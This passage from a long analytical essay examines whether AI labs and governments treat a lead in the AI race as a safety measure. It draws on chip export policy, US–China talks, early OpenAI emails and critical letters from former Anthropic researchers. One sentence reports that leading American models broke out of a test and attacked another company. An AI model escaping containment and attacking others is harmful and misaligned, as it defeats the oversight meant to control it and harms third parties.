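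The omissions are more awkward for Anthropic. Congressional offices were still receiving the draft in September 2026, the month Amodei told the public that the industry had to slow down, but it contained nothing about pacing. Cimino said the idea was too new for Anthropic to have worked out how to write it into law. That explanation is plausible for a text drafted before the essay, but it will become less plausible with each later version that omits pacing.

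Anthropic, though, asked for less protection from liability than its competitors had. By Cimino's account, the draft preserved state common law, under which people harmed by AI can sue the company that made it. In March 2025 OpenAI had wanted protection for companies that took part in voluntary testing, and Google had opposed holding developers responsible for their customers' misuse. Anthropic could have asked for similar protections in its own bill. This counts against the claim that all its proposals benefit it, though Anthropic can expect fewer lawsuits than a less careful company.

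### Whether people chose companies that fitted their views

Companies' positions could match their businesses because beliefs shaped the businesses. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders were already worried about powerful AI when they left OpenAI, and they had no product to protect. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Moves like his make Anthropic's staff more worried than OpenAI's without either company changing anyone's mind.

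The same may be true of people who think the danger is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who joined Meta in 2013 and led its AI research for much of the time after that, dismissed warnings about extinction and championed open research. He kept both opinions after leaving at the end of 2025 to start his own company, so his Meta salary was probably not the reason for them.

Selection explains much less about Nvidia. Huang co-founded it in 1993 to make graphics chips, long before anyone had to decide whether to sell AI chips to China, so he could not have chosen the business to fit his views on that question. Selection also doesn't explain Meta's changes between 2025 and 2026, since Zuckerberg was in charge throughout.

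The people who write to governments may also think differently from the people who build the models. Lehane came to OpenAI in 2024 from a career in political campaigns and corporate lobbying, and his job is to find arguments that officials will accept. Employees of competing frontier companies signed the July 2026 appeal for pacing before any of those companies had asked Congress to slow them down. A company's submission is therefore good evidence of what the company wants but not of what most of its researchers believe.

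## Whether governments acted as if a lead were a safety measure

Governments can protect a national lead by blocking chip exports or use it up by making their own companies slow down, while companies can only lobby for one. An official who wants a lead to allow time for safety work should have some idea how much time the work needs, protect the lead until the work is done, and make companies use the time for it. An official who mainly wants power or exports has no reason to slow domestic companies down, and might give up part of the lead for enough money.

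### As large a lead as possible

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (September 2022) is the best-known statement of American policy. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips.

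He was talking about chips, though the phrase is easy to misread as a goal for AI. He listed AI among several computing technologies and considered biotechnology and clean energy just as important. His reasons were economic growth, military strength and making technology work for democracies. He said export controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, which showed that such controls could weaken an adversary on the battlefield. He did not mention AI escaping human control, or any safety work that a lead would give time for.

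The size of the lead Sullivan wanted also fits a contest for power better than a plan for safety. A lead for safety work only has to be long enough to finish the work, but in a military contest a larger lead is always better. Someone who had no idea how long the safety work would take might also want as much time as possible, but Sullivan gave no sign of reasoning that way. He spoke two months before ChatGPT came out, when few people in Washington worried about losing control of AI, so he probably wasn't hiding a safety motive. But the government wanted a lead before it had a safety reason for one. Officials who later added that reason could have been either rationalizing an existing policy or giving a second good argument for it.

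On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department put the policy into rules. It required licences, which it would mostly refuse, for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The department said that China was using such chips for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance that violated human rights.

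The limit on exchanging data was easy to get around. Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers a version that exchanged 400 and calculated just as fast. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 chips modified in the same way. The department closed this loophole after a year, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

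### What Biden's officials believed about AI

The news report on Biden officials' private remarks describes them as unusually blunt about beating China. This doesn't reveal much difference between their public and private reasons, because they seem to have stated the same aim more harshly in private. Sullivan had already told a public audience that the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it. He later said in ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan* that he had believed from the beginning that competition with China was a defining feature of modern geopolitics.

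By the end of Biden's term, some officials also expected AI to advance quickly. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems soon, probably during Donald Trump's presidency, and that American security depended on staying ahead. Sullivan told Axios in January 2025 that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. These beliefs are a reason to want a democracy to lead, but to justify a lead as a way to gain time for safety work, officials also needed a view about how long alignment would take.

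Biden's government came closest to combining the aims of leading in AI and making it safe in October 2024, when Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI. Its premise was that advances in frontier AI would soon have significant effects on national security, and its first aim was for the United States to lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024).

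The White House memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) carried out an instruction in an executive order Biden had signed a year earlier. That order had required companies to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The memorandum told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers had to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, which would be an early form of recursive self-improvement.

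A government would learn from testing when to use its lead to slow down. But companies took part voluntarily, and Biden's memorandum did not require them to stop if a model failed. His officials also had no rule for how test results should change their policy of staying ahead.

Biden also negotiated with China while he tightened the chip controls. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This suited both governments and did not slow either one's progress in AI.

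After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had long assumed that China was a few steps behind in the same race and that the American lead would last. He argued that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" to prevail. This suggests that the government he had served had not settled what its lead was for or how large it needed to be.

### The Trump administration's plan to win

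Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In July his administration published its AI Action Plan. In an introduction that Chiang reproduces on a personal website, three senior officials called the plan a "roadmap to victory" and its aim "global AI dominance". According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats winning the race as a matter of national security and the economy.

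The plan does recommend some safety work, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. But these measures do not depend on how far ahead the United States is, and the plan does not propose using a lead to make time for safety research.

Vice President JD Vance was one of two officials who did connect policy to beliefs about AI. In May 2025 the journalist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because if China carried on, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. He was questioning a pause on the grounds that the leader's values matter. But if the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause without being overtaken, so his worry is also a reason to want a lead that companies would use to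 pause.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were performing about equally well and none had improved itself so much that it left the others behind. If he was right, a few months' lead would not decide very much, and it would matter more whether the world built its AI on American technology. His stated view of takeoff therefore gave him a reason to favour exporting chips, although he also had financial interests in the industry. The same view weakens the case for treating the race as an emergency, but the administration continued to treat it as one.

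### Selling chips to the rival

The administration's chip sales are the hardest of its policies to reconcile with the idea of a lead as a safety measure.

| Date | What the government did | Terms | Reason officials gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | No set limit on time | The chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| July 2025 | Told Nvidia that it would grant the licences | Case by case | Trade talks over rare earths; keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
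| August 2025 | Agreed to take a share of sales | 15% of revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip | The chip was old, and the government should get something for allowing its sale |
| December 2025 | Announced sales of the much stronger H200 | Approved customers only; 25% for the government | American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers |
| January 2026 | Published rules for the H200 | Outside testing; no military use; at most half as much as Nvidia sells in the United States | Security conditions would make the sales acceptable |
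| November 2026 | Tightened access to advanced chips | Limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres; H200 still allowed with a licence | Protecting the American lead |

The H20 licences came about a week before the Action Plan, in which the administration called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. The prosecutor in that case said the country that controlled these chips would control AI.

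A simple model shows how many months chip sales to China could take off the American lead. Suppose the American leader has *R* times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, and both double theirs every *d* months. The rival will reach the leader's present level after *d* × log₂(*R*) months. With a doubling time of 6 months and 8 times as much computing power, the lead is 18 months. If imported chips then double the rival's computing power, the ratio falls to 4 and the lead to 12 months. Any sale that doubles the rival's computing power shortens the lead by one doubling time, however large the lead was.

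The model leaves out better algorithms, talent and copying, so it probably overstates the effect of chips. But a government that wanted a lead for safety would need an estimate of this kind. Losing 6 of the 18 months of lead is serious if the safety work takes 15 months, but matters much less if it takes 3. When Trump announced the sales, he talked about jobs and revenue and gave no such estimate.

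The government still kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips from China and limited how many H200s Chinese companies could buy. These limits amount to staying a generation or two ahead, the approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022. An official who thought a modest lead was enough could defend them. The payment to the government is harder to explain as a safety measure, because a fee doesn't make a chip less useful for training dangerous AI.

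### Whether sales keep China dependent

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 licences by arguing that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. If Chinese companies write their software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it hard to switch, and their money will not go to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. If China stayed dependent, the United States could also threaten to cut off its supply later. Jensen Huang has made a version of this argument for Nvidia, and both versions are stronger if the decisive stage of AI is many years away.

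Selling chips to China can make it dependent on American technology only if Chinese companies buy them. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because there were so few orders, the sales had created little dependence, but they had also done little to reduce the American lead.

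If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, the argument for selling gets weaker. Refusing to sell would then hold Chinese AI back for many years, and controls would be unlikely to quickly produce a strong Chinese rival to Nvidia.

The administration also had a reason unrelated to dependence. Lutnick said the H20 licences were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which the United States needs for its industry and weapons and which China could withhold. Exchanging some computing power for magnets may have been sensible, but in doing so officials treated the lead as something they could trade.

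### Bessent's warning

Bessent came closer than other American officials to claiming that a lead raises other countries' standards. In May 2026 he told CNBC that he did not think China would discuss AI with the United States if China were ahead. He said the United States would therefore put its own best practices and values into the talks and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

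In June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked it above safety problems and job losses, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese account of the speech. By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as warning, at the same event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, that there would be "no day after tomorrow".

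The remark was convenient, because he was answering a question about local opposition to data centres. But he blamed the companies for much of that opposition and thought it would be easy to give them a D− for how they dealt with residents, according to 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026). The Chinese-language article also quotes him as saying that even the $1.5 trillion defence budget would not matter if China overtook the United States in AI.

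We can compare that warning with what the government could earn from H200 sales to China. Suppose losing the race would cost the United States only one year's defence budget, far less than Bessent implied. If the sales raised the chance of losing by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 billion. If Chinese customers spent the $50 billion a year that Huang once hoped for, the government's 25% share would be $12.5 billion. So even a one-point increase in risk would make the sales a bad deal, unless they brought other benefits or also made China less likely to win. With few orders, both the risk and the revenue would be much smaller.

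This does not show that Bessent was insincere, because he was not in charge of the sales. He said in May that the Commerce Department made the decisions about the H200, and AsiaOne reported that he and Lutnick had expressed different views on chip restrictions. A government's policy can be inconsistent even if each official is consistent. But someone deciding how far to trust the American government with a lead has to judge it by what it does, and it kept licensing the H200 after Bessent's warning.

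In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. The move risked annoying China days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and it is the best evidence that the administration was guarding its lead. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the move came during a scandal over suspicions that a businesswoman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Fear of spying may therefore explain the timing, though China called the accusations groundless and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that any secrets had been compromised.

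### Refusing rules in order to stay ahead

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want to lose America's edge.

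Trump's answer depends on believing either that the dangers are exaggerated or that whoever is ahead can handle them. A few weeks earlier, the most advanced American models had broken out of a test and attacked another company. That was evidence against both beliefs, and he did not explain why it had not changed his mind.

Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also planned a regular dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But Lawder and Freifeld report that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails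 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent's and Trump's positions are circular when combined. Bessent wanted a lead because it would bring China into negotiations and let the United States set the rules, while Trump avoided new rules because they might cause the United States to lose its lead. A country that follows both men's reasoning will never get the rules that were supposed to justify its lead. Rules that bind both countries equally could avoid this problem, because they would leave the lead about where it was.

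Some of what the two governments agreed on does not slow AI progress in either country. This includes a hotline, which helps prevent an accident from turning into a war, and the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Bessent also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, which could eventually help with a deal on pacing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into what the word meant. Trump had ordered the federal government in September to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so when American officials talk about a race for superintelligence, they may just mean AI. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that they expect a fast takeoff.

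Trump's main domestic response to the summer's incidents was an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

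A company could follow all of this and still train its next model as fast as it liked. If Trump had wanted to use the American lead for safety work, this was the obvious time, because the heads of the leading companies had just said publicly that they would be willing to slow down. He also had little reason to worry that one company would gain by ignoring a request to slow down, since the six most important ones were in the room.

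On one occasion, officials used the time gained by a delay to improve security. In the spring, while Anthropic was withholding its Mythos models from the public, the Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal. In June Trump ordered the government to strengthen its cyber defences and develop classified tests of AI models, as summarised in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had seen what the models could do to computer systems and acted on it, though it was Anthropic that decided to wait.

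### Britain's position

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, linked policy to recursive self-improvement more directly. In a statement on 30 November 2026, which his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate an agreement covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of serious incidents.

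Burnham's proposal follows from the danger he describes, since a country that fears losing control of AI has a reason to want rules for everyone. But Britain would give up little, because it has no lead over the United States or China, and it would gain influence by hosting the negotiations. We would learn more about the strength of his belief if Britain placed requirements on the developers working in London, including Google DeepMind.

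### How Beijing describes the competition

Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's September proposal for pacing as a Cold War tactic. Chinese state media had used similar language long before anyone in the industry was asking for a slowdown. Lamb (2022), in an opinion article for the state broadcaster CGTN, accused Sullivan and the Biden administration of an "ideological Cold War mentality" in their plans to keep America's technological lead. Chinese officials use the phrase for almost any American attempt to stay ahead, so it is weak evidence of what they think about the danger from AI.

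They have a fair complaint, though, since Sullivan openly wanted the largest possible lead and Amodei's plan would keep the chip controls. They could think slowing down is a good idea and still reject an offer that would keep them in second place.

The Chinese government's statements emphasise cooperation and development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on its development and governance, according to 观察者网.

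Chinese calls for cooperation serve China's interests, just as American talk of leadership serves American interests. A country that is behind benefits if the leader shares its technology and lifts its export controls. We should therefore give these calls as little weight as American speeches about democracy, and look for actions that require a sacrifice. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

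### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China competes with the United States in AI, but this doesn't show that it is trying to build superintelligence first. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it has spent heavily on making its own chips. A country might do both because it wants a strong AI industry.

China's main AI policy in 2025, "AI Plus", promoted the use of AI throughout the economy, which fits Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's doubts about a state race to superintelligence. It aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government expecting a rapid takeoff would probably be more interested in giving one developer enormous computing power.

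Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. But Alibaba planned that year to spend about $53 billion over three years on AI and cloud computing, while Amazon spent more than twice that in 2025 alone, mostly on data centres.

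China's lack of interest in the H200 is also evidence, and stronger evidence than a speech, because it leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Beijing would discourage purchases if it were racing to build superintelligence within a few years, and a 60% chance if it cared more about making its own chips in the long run. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that China was racing should then lower that to 25%. The real change should be smaller, because Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them, so Beijing might discourage open purchases even if it were racing.

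China could still threaten an American lead. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in hacking skill, although there is no good evidence that its developer was part of a national race to superintelligence. A company can reach a dangerous capability by competing for ordinary customers and copying what works.

For an American official, whether China is racing or following matters most in predicting what would happen after a slowdown. If China were racing for superintelligence, it would use an American pause to get ahead, so the United States could safely give up only as many months as it was ahead. If Chinese companies are mostly following, an American slowdown would also slow them, as Daniel Kokotajlo argues, and the United States could take longer. The September meeting began a dialogue on AI but left the two countries' technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened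 at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The dialogue could help American officials find out which is closer to the truth if they asked about China's largest training runs as well as its accidents.

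## What private records and former employees reveal

Governments have published little about how officials argued over AI in private, so the best evidence of private reasoning comes from the companies. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later sued the company and Altman for turning a charity into a business. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released. If Mills was right that people give each audience the reasons it accepts, we should ask what the writer of each email wanted from its recipient.

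### Beating Google

In May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

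Altman was already making the argument for staying ahead before he had anything to sell. But he did not forecast takeoff or explain why Google would do worse. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that the safest future was one in which AI gave power to individuals. To reduce conflicts of interest, he wanted researchers' pay not to depend on what they built. He also proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. He wanted to hold back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

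Musk was worried about DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016, while urging his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman to offer researchers more money, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

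That may be a good rule in business, but it is dangerous in a race where precautions take time. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game, a leader in a close race takes half as much care if it thinks its lead is half its real size. Musk seems to have been sincerely afraid, but his rule would have made him see a close race whether or not there was one. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* puts his fear of DeepMind and Altman's remark about Google side by side.

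### Openness and a fast takeoff

In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out told Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous, and sent him a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered within an hour. He argued that if takeoff is fast and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to AI, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the result. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

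Sutskever's message contains the clearest reasoning about risk in the emails. He had no reason to expect outsiders to read it, and he tied the policy on openness to beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty and said when it should change. But he used risk to justify later secrecy, and his stated reason for being open at the time was hiring.

Two months later a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved. It said that sharing was the best approach for the world in the short term, and that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology later. The public version included the plan to become less open but left out recruitment. Brockman may have thought that hiring the best people was good for the world, so this was an omission rather than a lie. In 2023, when OpenAI refused to say how it had built GPT-4,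 it gave both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the safety reason later to protect a product.

### Money, China and control

In July 2017 Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results every year, about eight times as many graphics chips, a much larger staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough money OpenAI could help set the conditions under which AGI began. None of the four was safety research, and he didn't mention using an advantage to slow down. The money was for getting ahead, though he may have left those things out because he was asking for funding.

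On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure might no longer be right, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company making hardware, starting in 2018, and into a government project at some later date.

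The three men were already leaning towards a for-profit company when China came up, and fear of Chinese theft is a better argument for security than for taking on investors. The fear could have been a sincere extra reason, but it probably did not cause the change.

The founders then argued over who would run the new company, because Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Altman got the job. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control, though he expected his control to shrink as the board grew.

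On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, so they thought it would be a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. They were holding their own partner to the same standard as a rival, at the risk of losing their main funder. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding them until they committed to stay.

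In the same email they told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. By their own account, they hadn't looked closely at the deal because they expected to profit from it, which is how motivated reasoning usually works. Their account did not suggest that they had lied about the danger.

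Altman answered the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. By March 2018 he was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. In March 2019 he sent Musk a draft announcement of the new capped-profit company. According to the draft, OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit earlier but had feared giving up its mission. The emails from 2017 complicate that account, showing that the founders wanted a for-profit company but could not agree on who should control it.

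### The moral high ground

In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He soon concluded that it could hope to compete only if it was attached to Tesla, his car company. He had reasons to believe this, since OpenAI could not match Google's spending, but the plan would also have given his own company a leading AI laboratory.

Brockman tried to keep Musk's support by arguing that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep the moral high ground, he argued, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed elsewhere. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to communicate that it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published its Charter, which communicated that outlook by promising to stop competing.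 The private and public reasons match, so the Charter was probably not just for show. However, Brockman was writing to a donor who cared about safety, and he described the moral high ground as a tool.

In the same email, Brockman said he thought OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Someone who believed that would want OpenAI in front. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had yet solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for long.

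### How a lawsuit chooses the evidence

Both sides in the lawsuit chose the documents that helped them. In March 2024 OpenAI published emails to show that Musk had endorsed its fundraising. In one from December 2018, he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (Fortune, 2024). Musk's side wanted evidence that OpenAI had promised to stay a charity. The case was about a broken promise to a donor, so neither side had much reason to look for messages about whether OpenAI would use a lead to do safety work.

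Long passages of the collection are also blacked out, and almost all of it dates from before OpenAI had a successful product. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he would rather discuss fundraising and hardware in person than by email, so the record is probably thinnest on money. No lawsuit has made Anthropic's founding discussions public in the same way, and it would be unfair to judge OpenAI more harshly just because we can read more of its correspondence.

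The trial made exhibits public piece by piece, as The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes, but it produced no verdict on what they meant. Three weeks of testimony covered OpenAI's early days and Brockman's personal journal, among other things. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its decision. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the form. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

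### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that ran its research infrastructure. He left in late summer 2026. That November, Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he had left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence was good for the world.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted AGI to be built by people who understood the risks, that the company selects altruistic staff, and that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". He sees this sincerity as part of the problem. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good feel an altruistic duty to keep it ahead, and they can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked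 falling behind.

He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was unsure at first whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also lists safety policies that Anthropic abandoned under competitive pressure. In February it dropped its promise to pause alone. It also reversed a plan to end zero data retention, an arrangement in which the company keeps no record of what business customers ask its models.

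Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, including the outside evaluators and the delayed training run. But he thinks it has sped up the race overall by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers better models to copy, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also blames Anthropic's hawkish views of China and of its own competitors for holding back cooperation.

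His most original point is that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of everyone else, and especially of Altman, because it justifies pushing ahead by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. Take the forum reader's guess that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if a rival does. Suppose racing makes Anthropic 30 percentage points more likely to lead, but leaves less time for safety, which lowers the chance of things going well by 4 points whoever leads. Racing then gains 6 points and loses 4, so it is worth it. If the chance under a rival is really 70%, racing gains only 3 points and does harm. On these numbers, an employee who came to think a little better of OpenAI would have to conclude that their own work was making the world worse.

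Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic, where he had been surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he had been proud of might have done harm. 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that while he still worked there, he called the culture a "hive mind" without seeing how it affected his view of competitors. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes an outside observer who similarly concluded that Anthropic's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications".

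Zarkesh is a good witness to his own state of mind and to the mood around him. But he arrived in late 2024, so he knows about the early doubts over capabilities research only secondhand, though *Core Views on AI Safety* supports his account of the middle stage. His claim that Anthropic made the race faster is plausible, and Amodei has conceded part of it, but nobody has measured how fast the race would have gone without Anthropic. The change of strategy may also have been an honest response to the evidence, since holding back achieved less once OpenAI and Google were racing anyway.

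Events only partly support Zarkesh's suspicion about how Anthropic treats rivals. On 22 November OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, which laboratories usually guard closely. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", though he allowed that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a limit based on that measure. According to 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), Amodei gave the disclosure one approving sentence in his essay of 30 November, which Zarkesh found dismissive. Zarkesh also noted that Altman and Brockman's essay, published the same day, ignored Anthropic's proposals and concessions. But when Kaplan criticised the measure on 4 December, he also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together. That response was slow and grudging, but we wouldn't expect it from a company that could see OpenAI's moves only as tactics.

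Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). The closest thing to an answer is Amodei's defence of the race to the top, which addresses how being ahead affects standards but not how it affects the thinking of Anthropic's own staff.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

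Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation in early September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that Anthropic's staff think no rival will act as responsibly as they will.

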